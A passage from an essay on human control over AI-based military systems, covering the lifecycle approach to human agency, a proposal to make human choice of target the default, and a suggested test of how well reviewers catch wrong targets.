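*Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the whole lifecycle of a system. A related project, AutoPractices, has published a toolkit of best practices for commanders, engineers and others. Its map of practices, *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Center for War Studies, 2025), includes the principles that AI should not replace human decisions on the use of force, that people must be able to intervene at every stage, and that users and developers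 should exchange feedback even after a system is in service. At the UN in June 2026, Bode added that militaries need consistent records so that concerns and known risks reach people up and down the chain of command.

The lifecycle approach gives responsibility to the people who make many of the decisions, including designers, who can correct a screen that hides an aircraft's altitude when the officer using it cannot. The danger is that governments will use the approach to argue that careful design makes up for an operator who can do nothing, much as Israel and the United States already count design and planning as human judgement. To raise the standard, control at earlier stages would have to add to the operator's role, and replace it only where there was a good reason, as with the ship's gun.

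Feedback can also be recorded without changing anything, as happened with the Patriot's poor results in exercises before 2003. The existence of a reporting channel is weaker evidence than the number of operators' warnings that led to a change, how long the change took, and whether anyone stopped using the system in the meantime.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal would put more pressure on governments because it makes human choice of target the default. A state that wanted to use a veto instead would have to notify other states, describe the weapon and setting, and give its legal and ethical reasons. The major military powers are unlikely to accept this soon. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that exceptions for weapons such as the Phalanx would reduce these powers' resistance, but the disputes in Geneva also concern weapons for which no such exception would be justified.

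A military could test its own reviewers without waiting for a treaty. For example, it could mix 50 wrong targets into a test list of 500 and decide beforehand that reviewers, working at their wartime pace, must catch at least 45 of them and wrongly reject no more than 20 valid targets. If reviewers caught only 20 of the wrong targets, the military could stop using the system, or it could give them more time, better information or fewer targets and repeat the test to see whether control had improved. If officials instead lowered the pass mark to 20 because other armies' reviewers did no better, they would again be using current practice as the standard for judging itself.
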